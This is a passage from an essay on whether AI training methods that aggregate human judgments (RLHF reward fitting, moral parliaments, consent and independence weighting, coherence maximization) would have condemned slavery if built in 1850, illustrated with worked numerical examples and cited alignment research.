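|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
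| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In a national electorate, even a slight individual tendency to be wrong can make the majority almost always wrong. About 2.9 million men voted for president in 1848. If each had independently been right 49.9 percent of the time, the majority would have been right about once in three thousand votes.

The builder of 1850 cannot tell which column applies. A vote of 70 to 30 looks the same whether each voter is right 70 percent of the time or 30 percent, and to find out, the builder would already need to know the right answer. Baum makes the related point that calling a crowd's results "better" requires a standard that does not come from the crowd. Many people who favor aggregation were hoping to avoid needing such a standard.

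The judges' errors were not independent either. Suppose the newspapers and sermons everyone relies on are sound half the time, and each judge is then right 90 percent of the time. The other half of the time they are misleading, and each judge is right 40 percent of the time. A judge chosen at random is right 65 percent of the time overall. The majority of a huge crowd is almost always right when the sources are sound and almost always wrong when they are misleading. It is therefore right only about 50 percent of the time, and the builder would do better to ask one person.

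Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues expect that including more people will generally make feedback on questions of fact more accurate (*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 2024). Part of the slavery debate was factual, such as whether enslaved people were content. But the laws against Black testimony and abolitionist mail kept the same evidence from millions of white Southerners, so a larger sample of them would not have supplied it.

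### The voting rule inside the training method

Most AI builders today fit a scoring function to pairwise comparisons instead of holding an explicit vote. This method treats the judges as if they all shared one set of values and differed only by random error. When the judges' values do differ, the fitting procedure resolves the disagreement in a way nobody chose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, compares the training objective to a hidden ballot box.

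*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which voting rule this is. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the scoring function, including who the judge is. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

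They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats another one:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

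With only two answers, the Borda winner is simply the majority's choice. With three it may not be. Suppose the judges of 1850 compare keeping slavery as it is, restricting it and abolishing it (the shares are invented):

| Order of preference | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Keep, restrict, abolish | 51% |
| Restrict, abolish, keep | 35% |
| Abolish, restrict, keep | 14% |

On average, restriction beats the other two answers 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for keeping slavery and 31.5 percent for abolition. The AI would therefore recommend restriction, although a majority would rather keep slavery as it is. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors answers many people find acceptable over answers with strong but narrower support.

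That result is fragile, although abolition comes last or close to last whatever the builder does. If the middle group ranks abolition last, as David Wilmot might have, keeping slavery beats restriction by 68.5 to 67.5. If someone then adds a second wording of restriction, which every judge ranks just below the first, restriction wins again by 78 to 63. Conitzer and colleagues point out that chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers, so this sensitivity to duplicates is a practical problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace each set of judgments with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. On these ballots, that would favor keeping slavery in every version.

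Researchers have recently tried to make the hidden vote more faithful. In some simple models, the fitted scores can reverse a comparison on which every judge agrees, because the same few parameters have to fit all the other comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) sets out two tests for such failures. A method should respect any unanimous comparison, and if the majority's choices on every pair form a consistent ranking, it should return that ranking. These are reasonable requirements for a voting rule, but in the example above, a method that met the second one would put keeping slavery first.

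### Why comparisons lose the sum

Comparisons also hide most of the information about how much each person stands to lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much harm this can do in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person chooses by the same formula engineers use to fit scores, with the gap in scores replaced by $\beta$ times the gap in that person's own utilities, which run from 0 to 1. A larger $\beta$ means that people choose their better option more reliably. People who hardly care choose almost at random, so comparisons do reveal something about strength of preference, but they reveal less as preferences get stronger. With $\beta = 5$, someone whose utilities differ by 0.5 picks the better option 92 percent of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 1 does so 99 percent of the time.

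Suppose slavery costs each enslaved person a full point and gains each free person a tenth of a point. The ratio of loss to gain is ten, well above the break-even ratio of 6.2, so abolition gives the higher total. If everyone compares the two options by their own interests alone, the enslaved choose abolition 99 percent of the time and free people choose slavery 62 percent of the time. Because free people far outnumber the enslaved, slavery wins 54 percent of all comparisons, and the fitted model scores it higher. So even a builder who included every enslaved person as a judge, and asked only about interests, could end up with a model that favored slavery.

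In this example, abolition would have given people 1.6 times as much utility on average as the option the machine chose. Gölz and colleagues call the worst such ratio a method can produce its distortion. They prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$, or roughly 2.5 here. An alternative called Nash learning, which picks the answers that do best against any rival, comes close to that limit, while the standard method can do far worse. Nash learning would still choose slavery here, because slavery beats abolition, the only other option.

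Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what kinds of voters there are and what each kind wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some judges had rated chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the visible features of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the two were combined. The results revealed the conflict even though the model had been given no information about it. In 1850 a similar model would presumably have shown that slavery divided its judges, which would have been useful to know, but someone would still have had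 to decide what to do about the disagreement.

### The case for counting

The main reason to have an AI count everyone's judgments, despite their poor record on slavery, is that the alternative may be worse. If the builders do not count other people's views, they will probably use their own, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Slaveholders were richer and better educated than most Southerners, so a machine built in Charleston in 1850 would more likely have reflected the views of Calhoun, who defended slavery, than those of the abolitionist Garrison. A rule that counted everyone in South Carolina would have been about the best protection the enslaved could have had against such a builder.

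Conitzer and colleagues add that people are more likely to accept a system if they had a say in it. In June 1850 delegates from nine slave states met in Nashville to discuss what to do if Congress barred slavery from the western territories, and some of them favored secession. An AI that simply announced abolition would have met furious resistance. But enslaved people had never consented to slavery, so protecting it to keep the peace would have meant seeking acceptance from only some of the people the system governed.

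Counting judgments still requires the builder to make moral choices. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025; Kevin Baum, not Seth) argue that it only moves those choices to less visible steps, such as deciding whose judgments to count and how to combine them. The figures for 1850 support this, since abolition wins or loses depending on whether the builder counts the whole nation or only South Carolina, and whether the builder counts judgments or interests.

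Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would hold AI to a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness instead of targeting aggregated preferences. Accuracy would have helped in 1850, since a machine that checked the facts could not have repeated the claim that enslaved people were content. Lawfulness might have hurt. After September 1850 the Fugitive Slave Act made it a federal crime to help someone escape, so an AI that would not help people break the law could have done little for a fugitive. Kazeev and Phan do not claim that every law is just, but they treat unjust laws as a separate problem, and the question of slavery in 1850 was mostly about whether the laws that allowed it were just.

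A less drastic option is to give some people's judgments more weight than others'. The counting rules discussed so far are anonymous, which means the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI training should keep this democratic norm, since some judges know more than others and some merely repeat what they have heard. Under an anonymous rule in 1850, the ballot of a woman who had been sold away from her children would have counted the same as that of a man who had read about slavery in *De Bow's Review*.

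## Giving more weight to dissenters

For the 2 percent who voted for the Liberty party in 1844 to outweigh everyone else, each would have needed more than 49 times the weight of an ordinary voter. Under the rule against hindsight, a builder can't choose that number just because it would free the slaves, so something else about the dissenters has to justify the extra weight. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests considering how much an AI system affects them. A builder could also consider how serious a wrong the dissenters allege, how independent their judgment is, or how much they know.

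### Weighting by what is at stake

Suppose the builder isn't sure whether slavery is wrong, and gives that claim a credence (a degree of belief) of $p$. Let $L$ be how bad it would be to keep slavery if it is wrong, and $G$ how much would be lost by ending it if it is not. The builder then sides with the abolitionists when

$$p \times L > (1-p) \times G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{L+G}$$

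If the possible wrong is 20 times as grave as the possible loss, any credence above 1/21, just under 5 percent, that the abolitionists are right is enough to favor abolition. The builder could think the abolitionists were probably mistaken and still free the slaves. Philosophers call the general rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

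The rule doesn't include a way to set the credence. A builder who used the Liberty party's share of the vote would set it at 2 percent, and the rule would then favor abolition only if $L$ was more than 49 times $G$. Adding Black Americans, and assuming they all wanted abolition, raises the share to at least 15.7 percent and lowers the required ratio to 5.4. But a share of the vote doesn't measure how good the arguments are. A credence of at least 5 percent seems easy to justify, since Mexico, Britain and France had already abolished slavery.

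The usual objection is that this leads to fanaticism. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thought this theory very unlikely might still have to rearrange their whole life around it, because the alleged wrong is so large.

Defenders of slavery could make claims of that size too. In May 1850 James Henley Thornwell, a prominent South Carolina Presbyterian, told a Charleston congregation that the conflict over slavery was between Christianity and atheism, with human progress at stake. If the builder gives this a 1 percent chance of being right, and rates the loss at 10,000 on a scale where $L$ is 20, the expected loss from abolishing slavery is 100. Even if the builder is 50 percent sure that slavery is wrong, the expected wrong from keeping it is only 10,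 so the calculation favors keeping it.

One reply is to ignore very small probabilities. A cutoff of 3 percent would exclude Thornwell's view, but if the builder took credences from vote shares, it would exclude the abolitionists' view too. I think it is better to count only stakes that the other side would concede. Most slaveholders would have called it monstrous to enslave a white American. They denied that Black Americans had the same claim to freedom, so they disagreed with the abolitionists mainly about $p$ and much less about $L$. Thornwell's stakes would not count, because no abolitionist would have conceded that emancipation might destroy Christianity.

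Another option is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence at a given credence. There is no accepted way to compare how wrong something is under two moral theories, and Newberry and Ord discuss rescaling as one attempt to get around this. In 1850 it would have defeated abolition. If the only options are to keep slavery or end it, rescaling makes $L$ equal to $G$, and the abolitionists' theory needs a credence above 50 percent. Abolition would do better if the builder rescaled across every moral decision at once, since slavery could then matter more in the abolitionists' theory than in its rivals.

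### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a different answer, which he had been working on with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person or AI does what the parliament decides. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates believe that an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small party.

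In Bostrom's example, someone has 90 percent confidence in egoism and 10 percent in utilitarianism. That person acts mostly in their own interest but gives some of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates concede everything else in exchange. A theory's delegates cannot gain power overall by treating every issue as grave, since their bargaining power is still limited by their number.

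Suppose that in 1850 the theory that slavery is a grave wrong had 5 delegates out of 100. Those delegates could offer their votes on tariffs, banks and public land in exchange for votes on slavery, and delegates with no strong view on slavery should accept. But if more than half of the delegates thought slavery essential to a decent society, these trades could not produce a majority against it.

A compromise is more likely. Congress reached one in September 1850. It admitted California as a free state and ended the slave trade, but not slavery, in the District of Columbia, while the South got the Fugitive Slave Act. A small antislavery party in a moral parliament might have had to settle for something like Robert Breckinridge's plan for Kentucky, which would have freed nobody already enslaved there.

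This is only a guess, because the proposal leaves so much open. Newberry and Ord describe a family of possible parliaments with different voting rules, and *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) uses bargaining theory to study the idea. Newberry and Ord also admit that a parliament can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any approach must have this defect, be reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, or be too timid about them. The parliament also has a more concrete drawback for the abolitionists, because it stops Thornwell from winning with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by taking away the leverage that let them win with 5 percent.

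### Weighting by who is affected

The case for extra weight may have nothing to do with who is likely to be right. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, defines a rule under which a decision has authority only if enough of the people it affects agree to it, counting each person by their stake:

$$\sum_i s_i c_i \geq \theta \sum_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a person's stake, $c_i$ is 1 if the person consents and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the required share. Setting $\theta$ at 1 gives everyone affected a veto. Farzulla requires whoever applies the rule to defend both the list of affected people and the scale of their stakes.

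Suppose the list contains only the 3.2 million enslaved people and the 1.7 million free people who lived with a slaveholder. Even if everyone has an equal stake, the enslaved hold 65 percent of the total stake, so a simple majority favors abolition. If the builder adds every other free American and all of them object, a majority favors abolition only if an enslaved person's stake is more than 6.2 times a free person's, the same ratio as in the sum of gains and losses.

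Either side could have used a veto, since the enslaved never consented to slavery and slaveholders would not have consented to abolition. Slaveholders also had a well-developed theory to support theirs. John C. Calhoun wanted every major interest in the country to have the power to block the others, which he called a concurrent majority. He died in March 1850 and his treatise on the subject came out the next year, but he had been defending a state's right to block federal laws since around 1830.

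According to the University of Oregon's *Notes on John C. Calhoun, A Disquisition on Government*, Calhoun treated each interest as internally uniform. This left the enslaved out of his theory. He could speak of a southern interest only by letting the planters speak for everyone in the South, including the people they owned. A builder who recognized the enslaved as a separate interest would have had to give them the same veto as any other interest.

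Giving a veto to both the enslaved and slaveholders could have ended legal slavery. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* quotes Calhoun's proposal to give each interest either a share in making and executing the laws or "a veto on their execution". Slavery depended on the execution of laws. Patrols caught runaways, sheriffs sold people to pay their owners' debts, and after September 1850 federal marshals had to help return fugitives. With a veto, the enslaved could have stopped all of this. Slaveholders could have blocked an emancipation act, but with no slave law in force there would have been little need for one. They could also have blocked the prosecution of anyone who held workers by force, and they had most of the guns, so slavery might have continued without legal standing.

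A more general way to distinguish the two claims is to ask what each party would lose if the other left. A slaveholder whose slaves left would lose everything he claimed, because he claimed their labor, whereas an enslaved person whose owner left for good would lose nothing they had a claim to. Defenders of slavery would have answered that enslaved people needed their owners' care, but people who needed that care could have chosen to stay even if they were free to leave.

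The test gives awkward results in other cases. A creditor also loses when the debtor disappears, though the debtor agreed to the loan. Small children never agreed to their parents' authority, so the builder would need an exception for them, which is a problem because slaveholders often compared their slaves to children.

The same symmetry appears in recent work on AI training. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a designer who sets a welfare floor for each person and maximizes total welfare without pushing anyone below it. They prove that this is equivalent to giving person $n$ a weight of $w_n + \eta_n$ instead of $w_n$, where $\eta_n$ is above zero only if that person's floor is binding. They tested several floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Nobody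 fell below the chosen floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose, because keeping a small number of people above it greatly reduced the welfare of others.

This system measures harm by each person's own preferences, so slaveholders can claim protection too. One suggested floor is that nobody should do worse than under a machine that chooses at random. If the machine decides only whether to keep or end slavery, it has to give each option an equal chance, because any other odds would put one side below the floor. To get abolition, the builder would have to set the floor in common units, at a level that permits the loss of a plantation's workforce but not the loss of one's freedom. This requires the same comparison of losses as the sum did.

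### Weighting by independence

Courts in 1850 had long refused to hear witnesses who stood to gain from the verdict, though a few states had begun to relax the rule. A builder could apply the same idea to moral judgments, and could also discount a judgment if disagreeing would have been dangerous.

In probability terms, a judgment is informative to the extent that the person would have judged differently if the truth were different. One natural weight is

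$$w = \ln \frac{P(\text{judgment, if it is correct})}{P(\text{judgment, if it is mistaken})}$$

Suppose a planter would defend slavery with probability 95 percent if it were right and 90 percent if it were wrong. His judgment gets a weight of 0.054, the natural log of the ratio of those probabilities. Suppose a white Southerner would publicly condemn slavery with probability 5 percent if it were wrong and 0.5 percent if it were right. That judgment gets a weight of 2.3, so one such dissenter counts for about 43 planters. I invented these figures, but it is plausible that the dissenter should get more weight. James Birney, who had owned slaves, and Angelina and Sarah Grimké, who came from a wealthy slaveholding family in Charleston, all gave up money or safety to condemn slavery.

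| Judge | Judgment | Matched the judge's financial interest? | Was the opposite view dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planter | Keep slavery | Yes | Yes |
| Southern white who owned no slaves | Keep slavery | Often not | Yes |
| Northern white with no ties to cotton | Keep slavery | No | Sometimes |
| Southern white abolitionist | Abolish it | No | No |
| Person who had escaped slavery | Abolish it | Yes | No |

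The last row gives the main objection. No one had a stronger interest in abolition than enslaved people, so a builder who applied the rule evenly would discount their judgment as well as the planters'. Most of the weight would then go to white Northerners. Many of them thought slavery was wrong, but few wanted to abolish it, so the AI would probably condemn slavery without concluding that it should be abolished.

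*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) offers a solution, though it isn't about slavery. It distinguishes people whose judgments an AI developer uses as evidence from people whose judgments carry authority. Discounting a judgment because the person has a stake in the matter makes sense when the judgment is used as evidence. It makes much less sense when a woman says that she does not want to be sold, since she isn't testifying about a separate fact she might be biased about. A developer who accepts this can discount the planter's opinion that slavery is good for her and still give full weight to her refusal. But then her refusal counts mainly because she has authority over her own life, and the independence rule adds little.

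### Weighting by knowledge

Giving experts more weight would probably not have led the AI to support abolition, though expertise would have been the most respectable reason to weight judgments unequally. Ministers wrote many of the published defenses of slavery. Moses Stuart of Andover, one of the country's leading biblical scholars, disliked slavery but argued in an 1850 pamphlet that the Bible did not treat slaveholding as a sin in itself. In March 1850 the Harvard naturalist Louis Agassiz told a scientific meeting in Charleston that the human races had separate origins. Agassiz was not defending slavery, but its defenders found the theory useful.

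Other experts disagreed. Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University, condemned slavery in a widely used textbook on moral philosophy, though he kept his distance from the abolitionists. If the builder instead asked who knew most about slavery itself, planters would have claimed to know more than any Northern professor. Enslaved people had a better claim, since they knew both what planters did and what it was like to have it done to them.

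The builder might look for signs of competence that don't depend on credentials, such as consistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated how harmful chatbot answers were, and those who gave inconsistent ratings tended to be more permissive. Drawing panels of five only from the more consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 17 prompts. Screening for consistency in 1850 might have removed the Kentuckians who called slavery evil while threatening an abolitionist, but it would not have removed Calhoun, who was at least as consistent as Garrison.

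The jury theorem shows that a large majority can be reliably wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a cleverer method, meant to detect when a minority knows something the majority doesn't. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects whichever answer is more popular than predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted. "No" gets more votes than predicted, so the method selects it. Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote.

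Nobody asked Americans in 1850 to predict each other's views on slavery, so any result rests on assumptions. Suppose all Black Americans and 10 percent of whites favored abolition, or 24 percent of everyone. If white respondents thought only of other whites and predicted 10 percent, while Black respondents predicted 25 percent, the average prediction would be about 12 percent. Actual support would exceed that prediction, so abolition would be surprisingly popular and would win.

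But southern politicians often warned that the North was full of abolitionists. If white respondents believed them and predicted 30 percent, the average prediction would be about 29 percent, and the method would pick keeping slavery instead, even though nothing about slavery had changed. Prelec and colleagues also caution that their method can find only the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and southern law had kept much of the evidence from white readers.

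### Radicals on the other side

Some supporters of slavery were also far from the majority. In *Slavery Justified*, a pamphlet of 1850, the Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh argued that free society had failed working people and that slaves were better off. That May, an armed expedition landed in Cuba with the support of John Quitman, the governor of Mississippi, and many of its backers hoped to add the island to the Union as slave territory. Leonidas Spratt, a Charleston editor, began his campaign to reopen the Atlantic slave trade in 1853, so it would have been in the training data only if the AI had continued training after 1850.

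A rule that gives people extra weight for being far from the majority would have helped these men as much as Garrison. In South Carolina, where hardly anyone could openly defend abolition, it would have helped them more. The stakes, affected-party and independence rules can treat the two groups differently because they depend on a dissenter's circumstances. Fitzhugh, for example, was not proposing his own enslavement. An affected-party rule would have given a veto to the people Spratt wanted to import, provided the builder did not limit the affected parties to Americans.

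Rules based only on distance can also work against dissenters. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several scoring functions instead of one, so that the share of functions that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. They define an outlier as a function that disagrees with the population much more often than the best available function does. If every comparison were about slavery and 10 percent of people favored abolition, an abolitionist function would disagree with a randomly chosen person 90 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a function that followed the majority.

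They prove that a developer can drop outlier functions, to exclude any that might endorse behavior most people would strongly reject, and still match the population reasonably well. In 1850 most people would have strongly rejected both freeing the slaves and reopening the slave trade, and the calculation cannot distinguish between the two.

Other recent methods preserve minority views in proportion to their size. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) guarantees every group at least some fraction of its proportional share of the AI's choices. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, it gave each movie's supporters at least 49 percent of that share, while standard training left some groups with nothing. When there are only two options, the AI chooses each in proportion to the number of people who prefer it. If 10 percent of Americans had favored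 abolition, the AI would have recommended it one time in ten. For a decision about the law, this is hardly better than losing the vote, because the law must either allow slavery or abolish it.

Training on each group's judgments separately can at least keep a minority's views from disappearing. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues trained a separate scoring model for each of three groups and compared the results with those of a single shared model. The separate models narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, the test used 60 simulated raters who differed only in whether they preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, a much easier disagreement to accommodate than one about slavery. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026),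 a survey of such methods, points out that representing a disagreement doesn't determine what the system should do about it.

A model can also learn a minority's judgments in training and then lose them when it combines everyone's judgments into one answer. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three models on about 15,400 social media posts that people had labeled hateful, offensive or normal. One model had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. On posts where the annotators disagreed, all three models still matched the majority's label about 70 percent of the time. The model with separate outputs averaged them to reach its answer, which may have hidden minority judgments it had learned. An AI of 1850 could likewise have learned Frederick Douglass's judgments exactly and then lost them by averaging them with everyone else's.

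Muhumuza and colleagues suggest trying jury learning, in which the developer decides how much weight each group of annotators gets. They could not test it because their dataset does not record who the annotators were. The builder in 1850 would have needed that information to apply any rule based on a dissenter's position. The census could have supplied it for most slaveholders, but not for the people they owned.

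## Making the era's beliefs consistent

Counting and weighting both use people's judgments as given, but many Americans of 1850 held conflicting beliefs about slavery. Southern towns celebrated the Declaration of Independence on the Fourth of July but also held slave auctions. Coherence maximization handles such conflicts by keeping the beliefs that fit together best and dropping the rest.

An AI developer might like this procedure because nobody has to decide in advance who is right. If accepting slavery was an exception to Americans' other moral beliefs, an AI that removed such exceptions would have rejected slavery.

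Philosophers call a version of this reflective equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a person who starts with some views, looks for a few principles that would make sense of them, and goes back and forth adjusting both until they agree. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the starting views can concern a single case or a broad principle, so "that sale was cruel" and "all men are created equal" both qualify.

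Language models could also benefit from a procedure like this. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models several versions of the same moral dilemma, held them to one ethical theory at a time, and translated their answers into formal logic. The models contradicted themselves in up to 78 percent of comparisons, depending on the theory and the dilemma. A model trained on text from 1850 would have learned from people who contradicted themselves and each other.

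### Three beliefs that cannot all be true

The problem already appears with three beliefs:

- E: All human beings have equal natural rights.
- H: Black Americans are human beings in the sense E means.
- S: Slavery is permissible.

Any two of these can stand together, but all three cannot if liberty is one of the natural rights. Suppose the machine gives each belief a weight for how well supported it is, and keeps the consistent set with the highest total. It will then give up whichever belief weighs least. With some hypothetical weights, the totals are:

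| Weights | Total without E | Total without H | Total without S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E 5, H 3, S 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | Denies H |
| E 2, H 3, S 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Denies E |
| E 5, H 5, S 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 | Denies S |

Making these beliefs consistent requires changing at least one of them, but doesn't determine which. The AI would reject slavery only if it gave S less weight than both E and H. Proslavery writers rejected E or H instead. John C. Calhoun rejected E, telling the Senate in 1848 that it was false that all men are born free and equal. The Alabama physician Josiah Nott rejected H, arguing that Black and white people were separate species.

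So the builder has to defend the weights, which depend on what they are meant to measure. If a weight measures how widely people professed a belief, a 5 for E is justified, because Americans of every party praised the Declaration. But a 2 is easier to defend if the weight measures how many would have stood by E after seeing what it implied for Black Americans, because most Northern voters had refused Black men an equal vote.

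A builder who polled white Americans, or who deferred to the naturalists then arguing for separate human origins, might give H a 3. A builder who looked at how white Southerners behaved would give it a higher score. Their churches baptized enslaved people and their courts tried them for murder, which makes little sense unless enslaved people were human beings with moral duties. Frederick Douglass later made a famous argument from facts like these.

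S could deserve a 4 because fifteen states allowed slavery, several passages of the Bible seemed to accept it, and most white Southerners had never known a society without it. Slaveholders also had a great deal of money at stake, which explains why they clung to S but doesn't show that it was true. Rawls wanted to set aside judgments that people make when they stand to gain from the answer. If doing so cuts S to 2, the machine rejects S under the first set of weights, while E and S tie under the second.

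The example also relies on an unstated belief, that slavery violates the right to liberty even if ending it would be dangerous. A machine that gave this belief the lowest weight would drop it and keep E, H and S. Many white Southerners who disliked slavery reasoned roughly this way. In 1820 Thomas Jefferson compared slavery to having a wolf by the ear, because Americans could neither hold it nor safely let it go.

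Denying S also leads the machine only to condemn slavery. To conclude that slavery should be abolished, it would have to give up the further belief that the law should not free slaves without their owners' consent, and that belief has its own weight.

### Fitting many beliefs together

A whole society's beliefs are far too numerous to check by hand. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned coherence into a problem for a computer. The program sorts every belief into one of two groups, accepted or rejected. If two beliefs support each other, there is a positive constraint between them, which the program satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. If two beliefs conflict, there is a negative constraint, which it satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent sorting is the one with the highest score

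$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied constraints}} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the constraint between belief $i$ and belief $j$. The format cannot represent the conflict among E, H and S. As Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge, it handles only conflicts between pairs, and no two of those three beliefs conflict.

The format is also symmetric, because swapping all the accepted beliefs with all the rejected ones leaves $W$ unchanged, whatever the beliefs are. For 1850, suppose one group of beliefs includes "slavery is wrong" and "freed people could support themselves", while another includes "slavery is right" and "freed people would starve". Beliefs in the same group support each other, and beliefs in different groups conflict. An abolitionist accepts the first group and rejects the second, and a planter does the opposite. Both satisfy every constraint, so both get the same score.

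Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that coherence alone may have no connection to the truth. Working programs therefore give some beliefs priority, without guaranteeing that those beliefs will be accepted. In science, the favored beliefs are the results of observation and experiment. They write that the problem is more serious in ethics, though facts can sometimes help there too. A builder in 1850 choosing which moral beliefs to favor would have faced the same difficulty as with the weights of E, H and S.

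Finding the best sorting is also hard. For 100 beliefs there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible sortings. The problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every large case quickly. A program can save time by considering the beliefs one at a time, but it may then accept the weaker of two rival beliefs because it came first. Thagard and Verbeurgt suspect that people often reason this way. A white child in Charleston, for example, would have got used to slavery long before hearing about natural rights.

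A better algorithm guarantees a score of at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. In tests, it did as well as the best alternatives. But if the abolitionist and proslavery sortings scored within 12 percent of each other, the builder could not predict from the guarantee which one the algorithm would produce.

### Moving between cases and principles

Reflective equilibrium separates the views a person holds from the principles that are supposed to explain them. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of how the two adjust to each other. An imaginary person has a set of commitments $C$, which are the sentences the person accepts, and a theory $T$, which is a set of principles. The model scores the pair on three measures:

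- Account is higher the more closely the theory's implications match the commitments.
- Systematicity is higher when a small number of principles implies a lot.
- Faithfulness is higher the fewer of the starting commitments, $C_0$, the person has given up.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

$$Z = \alpha_A\,\text{account}(C,T) + \alpha_S\,\text{systematicity}(T) + \alpha_F\,\text{faithfulness}(C \mid C_0)$$

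The three weights add up to 1. In the main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, so the theory's simplicity counts for a lot and closeness to the starting views counts for little.

The search alternates between two steps. The program first holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

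One of Beisbart and colleagues' test cases has two rival principles and five judgments, labeled only with letters and numbers. This table restates it as an argument about slavery, with made-up wording but the same pattern of implications.

| Judgment | "All people have equal rights" | "The abler race should govern the other" |
|---|---|---|
| White men without property should vote | Implies it | Silent |
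| Courts should hear Black witnesses | Implies it | Rules it out |
| Killing a slave is a crime | Implies it | Implies it |
| An owner may keep people he inherited | Rules it out | Implies it |
| Owners must support slaves too old to work | Silent | Implies it |

A moderate white Kentuckian could have accepted all five judgments without contradiction, but neither principle fits them all. The model has two equally good end states, one built around each principle, and which one it reaches depends on a random tie-break.

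In the run Beisbart and colleagues describe in detail, the person first combines the principle that stands here for racial rule with a separate principle that white men without property should vote, and gives up the view that courts should hear Black witnesses. But one principle scores better than two, so the person then keeps only the principle for racial rule and no longer has a view on whether those white men should vote.

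Changing one starting judgment breaks the tie. If the person starts out thinking that an owner may not keep people he inherited, the model settles on equal rights. Because the example is symmetric, the model settles on racial rule if the person instead starts out thinking that courts should not hear Black witnesses. Most slave states already had this rule about witnesses in their laws.

The search usually reaches the highest score available. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 95 percent of the runs reached that score. With 500 random settings of the weights, 88 percent did. However, the highest score depends on where the person started, so these results do not show that people with different starting points will agree.

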